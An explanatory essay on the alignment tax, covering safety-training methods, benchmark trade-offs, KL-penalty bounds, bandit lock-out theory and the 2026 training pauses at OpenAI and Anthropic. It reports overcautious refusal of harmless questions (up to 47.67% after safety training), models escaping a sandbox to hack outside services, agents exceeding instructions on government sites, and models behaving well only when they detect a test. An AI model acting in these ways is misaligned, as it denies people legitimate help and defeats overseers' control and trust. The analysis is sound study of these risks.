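At each training step, the computer calculates a direction in which to adjust the model's numbers. Projection removes the part of that direction that would affect existing skills. Suppose a model has two numbers, training on the safety data would change them by (−3, 4), and general skills depend only on the first number. Projection makes the change (0, 4), so the model still becomes safer but its first number stays the same. Sun, Zhang and colleagues estimate the directions to protect from as few as 100 to 200 examples per skill.

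The protection is only approximate. A very small step has almost no effect on the chosen examples, but the effects of many steps can add up, and skills outside those examples have no protection. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, projection still left the instruction-following score almost 10 points lower after both stages, at 57.67 compared with 67.28. The imitation stage also took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary training, so projection avoids part of the performance loss but makes training slower.

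*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect a model's skills during safety training. The researchers feed the model 1,000 general examples and allow only changes that leave each layer's response to the resulting signals nearly the same. Suppose a layer computes 2a + b, and b is zero for every general example. Changing the formula to 2a + 5b has no effect on those examples, but it can change how the model responds to a harmful request for which b is 1.

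On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their method cut harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 13.83% to 0.50%, while accuracy on the MATH mathematics test barely changed, from 74.80% to 75.05%. W-DOOR, another training method, cut harmful answers to 0.51% but lowered MATH accuracy to 37.15%. A third method, SafeRLHF, lowered accuracy to 44.63% and raised harmful answers to 32.25%. Two methods can therefore reach nearly the same measured safety with very different effects on accuracy, so a large loss under one of them doesn't show that safety itself requires that loss.

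Like the conservative bandits of Wu and colleagues, which always had to keep their total reward close to that of a default, these methods apply a constraint throughout learning to protect what the system can already do. But the constraint protects capability, while safety is the training objective. A theorem showing that such training preserves capability therefore does not establish whether each intermediate version of the model is safe.

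### What the average scores leave out

In *SAVeR2* (November 2026), Sun, Liu and colleagues use a similar projection but remove part of a safety update only when it conflicts with reasoning. In the two-number example, they would leave a change of (3, 4) alone if increasing the first number improves reasoning. They tested models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters and report that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax.

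Average scores changed little after safety training, but they are a rough measure of its effect on capability. Across five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 45.94 to 47.39, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 65.50 to 64.82, and the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 73.35 to 73.84. One of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 questions. The 14-billion-parameter model answered one more of them correctly after safety training, which alone added 0.67 to its average, more than the whole gain. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell only slightly, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.76 to 33.73.

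The larger loss is that the safe model refuses many harmless questions. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused an average of 4.67% of them across three tests. After safety training, it refused 47.67%. A version also trained on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones refused 22.33%, but its average safety score fell from 98.99 to 96.05. The capability results for this model appear to come from the version that refused almost half of the harmless questions, since the safety scores match exactly. A mathematics test wouldn't reveal these refusals because its questions don't look dangerous.

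The largest model in the study was DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. After safety training, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.63 to 85.29, while the share of test cases in which it correctly identified the risks in its reasoning rose from 37.98% to 72.99%. This is a small loss for a large improvement, but MMLU is the only general test in that comparison, and the original DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025.

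Measurements of this kind almost always use open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Outsiders can rarely compare a company's strongest model with a version that never had safety training, so they usually can't measure the loss in capability this way.

### Deciding what to hold fixed

Researchers can also measure the trade-off in reverse, by training a safe model on a new skill and checking how much safety it loses. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods this way, using the same data and model for each. With little training, the methods differed in skill but hardly in how often jailbreaks succeeded. The differences in safety grew with more training.

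After 800,000 tokens, or word fragments, of mathematics training, two methods did especially well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Inoculation prompting adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training questions so that the model links such behaviour to those requests. It reached 73.5% accuracy, and jailbreaks succeeded 9.3% of the time. ORPO combines imitation with comparisons of safe and unsafe answers. It reached only 60.0% accuracy, and jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time, so a developer who chose it over inoculation prompting would give up 13.5 points of accuracy to stop another 0.6% of attacks.

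Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning makes models more vulnerable than methods that restrain learning, such as a penalty for moving away from the original model. But averaged across all training lengths and five kinds of jailbreak, attacks on the mathematics models succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.5% with the penalty, the highest rate of the six methods. How much restraint helps therefore depends on the attack and on how long training lasts.

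In June 2026, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues argued in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first set a capability goal and then measure safety in models trained to meet it. Otherwise, the result can depend on arbitrary choices, such as when to stop training. They trained four small models on five datasets with four settings each and tested them after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and less common later. The final version usually had the best accuracy, so developers would most likely use it. A study that stops after one pass could report a loss of safety that the finished model doesn't have.

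They also found that a model can look unsafe because it has lost the ability to write. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered requests for harmful information with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automated judge that many of these studies use in some version, marked many of those answers as unsafe. Conversely, a judge that checks only whether the model complied could count a broken model as safe. Either mistake distorts the apparent tradeoff between safety and capability.

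### How far a model can move from its reference

Many training methods penalize a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before that stage of training. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's answers. If a model starts with many equally likely answers and drops half of them, each remaining answer becomes twice as likely, and the KL is ln 2, or about 0.69.

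A small KL limits how much the average reward can rise. The limit assumes that rewards under the reference model are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then:

**average gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)**

The proof starts with a standard inequality from information theory. For any positive number λ, λ times the gain is at most the KL plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of exp(λ × (reward − average reward)). Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, that logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2, so dividing by λ gives a gain of at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. This bound is smallest when λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives the formula σ√(2·KL).

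A simple way to improve a model's answers is to sample 16 and keep the one with the highest reward. The KL is then at most ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, so the average gain can't exceed 1.92σ. If rewards follow a bell curve, the actual gain is about 1.77σ. Larger gains take far more samples, since the cap rises only to 3.44σ with 1,000 samples and 5.06σ with a million.

The same formula also limits losses. A test score between 0 and 1 has a σ of at most ½, so if the KL on the test questions is 0.02, the average score can't change by more than 10 percentage points. A KL penalty can thus protect capability, but it can also limit safety gains when the reference model is unsafe. Niu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty made their models much safer but clearly less capable, while adding the penalty preserved capability but made the safety gains much smaller.

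### Answers that are allowed but hardly ever appear

A KL penalty doesn't forbid any answer that the reference model could give. Suppose one answer has a reward of 1, all others have 0, and the reference model gives the rewarded answer once in a billion attempts. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, so β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal model's odds of giving the rewarded answer are exp(1/β) times the reference model's. At β = 0.1, it would still give that answer only about 22 times in a million, but at β = 0.04 it would do so almost 99% of the time.

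Raising the good answer's probability from one in a billion to one half takes a KL of about 9.7 nats, which isn't especially large. But reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces, and the chance of it producing the good answer even once in a million attempts is about 0.1%.

In a bandit problem with lock-out, the rule bars the learner from the better option no matter how long it plays. Here the model is always allowed to give the better answer, so in principle the loss is only a learning loss. In practice, training may end long before the model produces that answer, and the loss then lasts as long as a lock-out loss. However, more samples or better guidance can remove it without changing any safety rule.

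Rewarding partial progress can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to learn a good answer. Suppose the answer needs three ideas, and the model finds each with a probability of one in a thousand. If only the complete answer earns a reward, the model needs about a billion attempts to find it. If each idea earns its own reward, the model can learn them one at a time, and each takes about a thousand attempts to first appear.

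### Can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Suppose a base model, the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate with one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts per problem, the base model's average would be about 99% and the trained model's only 50%.

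Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could also solve almost every problem that the trained models could. These results suggest that training mainly concentrated probability on answers the base models could already produce, and made some others rarer.

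*ProRL*, published by Nvidia researchers in the same year, reached a different conclusion. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model failed in every attempt. Their method also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained one. The KL penalty then measures distance from the new reference, so the model can eventually move much further from its starting point than a fixed reference would allow.

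A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%, so repeated failure doesn't prove that the base model could never succeed. *ProRL* therefore shows that long training can make very rare answers common, but not that it creates answers the base model could never give. This distinction makes little practical difference to a developer with a limited number of attempts. The two results are compatible if short training mostly sharpens existing abilities, while longer training on varied tasks gradually builds new ones. Both results come from 2025 models, and neither establishes a limit for models trained with far more computation.

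Models can also learn from answers they didn't produce. Huang and colleagues started with s1.1-32B, a model that had learned its reasoning skills by imitating worked solutions. Like the mentor in safe exploration, a worked solution shows the learner something its own attempts might never have found.

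## What these results imply for arguments about the alignment tax

A developer who keeps an AI system safe may lose time (the learning loss), miss good systems that nobody can yet show to be safe (the lock-out loss), or give up systems that really are unsafe (the constraint cost). Arguments about the alignment tax often treat these as one loss, but different things reduce each of them.

| Loss | What the developer gives up | What reduces it |
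|---|---|---|
| Learning loss | time and money spent gathering evidence, and performance in the meantime | more experience |
| Lock-out loss | safe systems that no permitted test can show to be safe | new sources of information, or better-founded assumptions |
| Constraint cost | systems that break the limit | a looser limit, or a safe way to build the same ability |

In Leike's terms, learning loss is mostly a development tax and a delay before release, while the other two are performance taxes. One policy can involve more than one of them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Such a limit is a constraint cost because it rules out any system above it, no matter how well people understand that system. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before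 labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety improves, so to that extent the loss is temporary.

### Does the tax fade with experience?

Learning loss fades, provided that the developer's current system meets the safety limit with some slack and tests on permitted systems give information about the systems the developer wants to build next.

Even then, the total loss keeps growing while the average shrinks. The total may matter more in a race between companies, because the accumulated delay determines how far ahead a rival gets.

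The number of rounds matters too. Leaving out constants, an average loss of 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, is 0.1% after a million rounds but 32% after ten. A developer that learns something about safety from every training run has many rounds. If the important lessons come only with each new generation of models, it may have only a few, and a theorem about the long run is of little use.

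### Does safety impose a lasting ceiling?

Safety constraints permanently keep a learner below the best safe system only under much stronger conditions. Sridharan and Yoo's bound applies only if the learner must confirm that each option is safe before trying it, learns only from the options it is permitted to try, and couldn't confirm that any better option is safe even if it knew everything about the permitted ones. Otherwise the loss may still be large, but the theorem doesn't show that it is permanent.

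A fall in test scores after safety training is therefore weak evidence of a limit on what the system can achieve, since the training method may have caused it, as the comparison by Niu and colleagues showed.

The safety limit also puts a lasting ceiling on performance, but only unsafe systems exceed it. An objection to that ceiling is an objection to the safety limit itself, so better testing won't resolve it.

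### What a careless rival gains

In the nine-setting example from safe Bayesian optimization, the careful search ends at setting 4, which earns 4 per round. The best safe setting earns 8 and the best unsafe one earns 10, so a rival that ignores the limit can lead by 6. Of that lead, 4 is the careful developer's lock-out loss, the difference between setting 4 and the best safe setting. The other 2 comes from running the machine unsafely.

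The careful developer may be able to recover the first part by learning from a risk that a rival took. If the rival openly runs setting 8 without trouble, others can see that it is safe and copy it, which cuts an unsafe competitor's lead from 6 to 2. This works only if the rival reveals its results and the two machines are similar enough for those results to apply to both.

Copying can't recover the other 2 without breaking the limit. Their value to the rival depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose each round at the unsafe setting does damage worth 3. A rival that pays for the damage keeps only 7 of its 10, so it would do better at setting 8. If the damage falls on other people, it keeps the full 10. Legal liability can therefore remove the advantage of unsafe options, but it doesn't give the careful developer access to setting 8.

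In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies state that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. A shared rule would stop rivals from gaining a lead by ignoring safety, but it wouldn't remove the underlying losses. If every developer must stay at setting 4, they all still miss the safe setting that earns twice as much.

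### A model without exploration

Young offers a different formal account of the alignment tax, based on the geometry of a model's internal activity. It assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. Safety training shifts the model's activity, and a KL penalty limits the size of the shift to a budget, B.

The tax rate, τ, measures how far the safety direction overlaps with the capability directions. To calculate it, take an arrow of length 1 in the safety direction, find the part of it that lies in the space of capability directions, and square that part's length. The result is 0 if there is no overlap and 1 if the overlap is complete. A developer who wants every capability to stay the same can use only the rest of the arrow, so:

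**largest safety gain at no capability cost = B·√(1 − τ)**

With τ = 0.36, the developer can get 80% of the safety gain that the same budget would allow if capability didn't matter.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, capability depends only on the first, and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8). If the shift's length is limited to 1, a shift of (0, 1) gains 0.8 in safety and leaves capability unchanged. A shift along the whole safety direction gains 1 but lowers capability by 0.6. The first small loss of capability adds the most safety. Giving up 0.1 of capability raises the safety gain from 0.80 to 0.86, while increasing the loss from 0.5 to 0.6 adds less than 0.01.

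Because τ is a square, it gives the size of the overlap but not its sign, so an engineer who measured τ alone couldn't tell a large capability loss from a large gain. If the safety direction were (0.6, 0.8), τ would still be 0.36, but the full shift would raise capability by 0.6. Young allows for a negative tax, yet describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a capability loss, which is true only if the two directions oppose each other.

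Young also splits the tax rate into a part that lasts and a part that shrinks as models grow. The lasting part, τ0, comes from abilities that are inherently linked to safety. For example, persuading people and manipulating them may use the same skills, such as predicting what a reader will believe. The other part arises because a model with limited room has to store unrelated features in overlapping directions. In the simplest version, if a model has d dimensions and m′ capabilities unrelated to safety, the average tax rate is:

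**τ = τ0 + m′/d**

Suppose τ0 is 0.26 and there are 100 unrelated capabilities. With 1,000 dimensions, τ is 0.36 and the developer gets 80% of the possible safety gain with no alignment tax. With 10,000 dimensions, τ falls to 0.27 and that share rises to about 85%, but it can never exceed 86%, however many dimensions there are. If the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the part of τ above τ0 doesn't shrink at all.

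Engineers could test this by measuring the tax rate for each task across models of different sizes in the same family. A rate that keeps falling as models grow would suggest that the tax comes from a lack of room, while one that levels off would suggest an inherent link between safety and the task. Young leaves this experiment to future work. The paper also shows that several earlier results fit the geometry, but Young doesn't count them as evidence because many other explanations would fit them too.

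The paper argues that holding a capability fixed can ease a conflict between two safety goals. Doing so can't increase the overall safety gain, because it only removes possible changes. Suppose the two goals are unrelated to each other and overlap with reasoning by 0.6 and −0.6. With a budget of 1, the largest gain that both goals can share equally is 0.71, whether or not reasoning has to stay fixed. Fixing reasoning lowers the most that either goal could gain alone from 1 to 0.8, so the unchanged shared gain goes from 71% to 88% of that maximum. It is still useful to know that, in this case, preserving reasoning doesn't reduce the gain both goals can share.

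Young's model involves no exploration because the developer already knows which directions represent safety and capability, so no safe option can be locked out. The lasting part of the tax most resembles a constraint cost, and the other part shrinks as the AI system gets larger, not as it gains experience. Young's model also covers only small changes and average behaviour. Young expects the tax to be higher when a system has to withstand deliberate attacks.

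### Can results about bandits apply to language models?

Nobody has a certified safe set for a language model. To build one, a developer would need a reliable measure of risk and a sound assumption about how risk changes from one model to the next. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) writes that the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls about which models to block. So nobody can apply a bandit theorem's rate of loss to an AI company.

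Under the theorems, the right thing to check is still whether permitted tests reveal anything about the forbidden step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August 2026 while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. If small runs predict the large one's behaviour, the wait is a learning loss. If some dangerous behaviour appears only at full scale, the company could repeat the small runs for years without settling the question.

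A stronger objection is that developers can let models fail freely in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where mistakes are meant to do no harm. They then don't have to certify each step, and the lock-out theorems don't apply. This is correct as long as the sandbox holds. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

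Limiting the harm from a model's mistakes can therefore be expensive. After the incident, OpenAI required stronger isolation for risky work and cut more of it off from the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation used to run models) being monitored. If monitored inference makes up half of a company's computing, monitoring adds 10% to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. The rule that no run may escape its isolated environment is also an every-step constraint, even if the model can take any action inside that environment.

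Safety limits also change over time, although most of the bandit theorems treat them as fixed. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that the upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it began to monitor all inference in which Astra could use tools. That month, Anthropic said the safeguards in a 186-page report would make a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, Anthropic had raised its standard and delayed its next model.

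If anything, this difference makes the theorems too optimistic. In the nine-setting example, tightening the limit by 0.5 lowers the best reachable reward from 4 to 3. A new standard can also bring back a learning loss that had already faded. Suppose a new generation of models starts every six months, and each needs six weeks of extra safety work before training. Each delay ends, but together they take up almost a quarter of the developer's time. The work may get quicker with practice, as it did for OpenAI's early language models.

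A developer can also pay for information that a bandit learner can't get. For example, OpenAI runs detectors on its models' internal activity, and Anthropic has given outside evaluators access much like that of its employees. Lock-out therefore need not be permanent for a developer, who may be able to end it by paying for research. But the research has to bear on the open question. If a test gives the same result for a trustworthy model and for one that behaves well only when it detects a test, the developer can't use it to clear either of them.

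### What the delays of 2026 cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training on safety grounds in the second half of 2026. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

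The effect on what AI can do may be far smaller. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, though the group considers this a slight underestimate. Most progress continued because Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research. The true effect could be smaller still if, as one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered, Anthropic would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

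A shorter wait can cause a longer delay if it applies to every model. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models during its first 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, more than twice the length of the wait in both cases.

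Lifland's median estimates are that the 14-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures agree fairly well with Gould and Bostock's, but both sets come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. They show why the length of a pause is a poor measure of the tax. A delay to one project matters little if other work can continue, but a short delay can add up if it affects a step that every later model depends on.

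OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. In September it paused training again after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said earlier in September that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

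Safety work has slowed releases as well as training. OpenAI held back Astra in August over its possible hacking abilities, but a version was public by December, so that loss was temporary. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which OpenAI reportedly scrapped the release of a new model after its researchers raised concerns. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI gave up a dangerous model that nobody should have had, or whether customers lost a useful one because the company couldn't show it was safe.

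### Why some expect a small tax and others a large one

Those who expect a small tax can point out that nobody has clearly shown any of the measured losses to be permanent. Better training methods have removed much of the damage to test scores, the overhead of monitoring is known, and a six-week delay may hold back capabilities by only a few days. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down to give risk prevention time to keep up, and predicts that progress will still seem fast.

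Caution may also offset part of the disadvantage it creates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that responsible companies attract talented people. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices. If rivals copy them, the careful company's disadvantage shrinks.

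The best argument that the alignment tax is large is that today's companies are working to a safety standard that is much too low. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown probably requires an international agreement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future ones.

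The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait hardly slows the car. Similarly, a safe learner that doesn't know how steeply risk can rise can't certify even a short step as safe, and taking the step more slowly doesn't help unless it learns something on the way.

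Much of this disagreement is about which safety standard to use when measuring the alignment tax. If a company chooses a standard it can meet in six weeks, it will measure a six-week delay. Requiring high confidence before anyone builds superintelligence could delay development by years. The small figures from 2026 aren't evidence against that estimate, because no company has tried to meet such a requirement.

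The other crux is whether evidence from weaker systems applies to stronger ones. If it does, even a wait of several years is a learning loss, and researchers can shorten it by running more and better tests. If it doesn't, further tests on weaker models won't show that stronger ones are safe, and a long slowdown helps only if researchers use the time to find a different kind of evidence.
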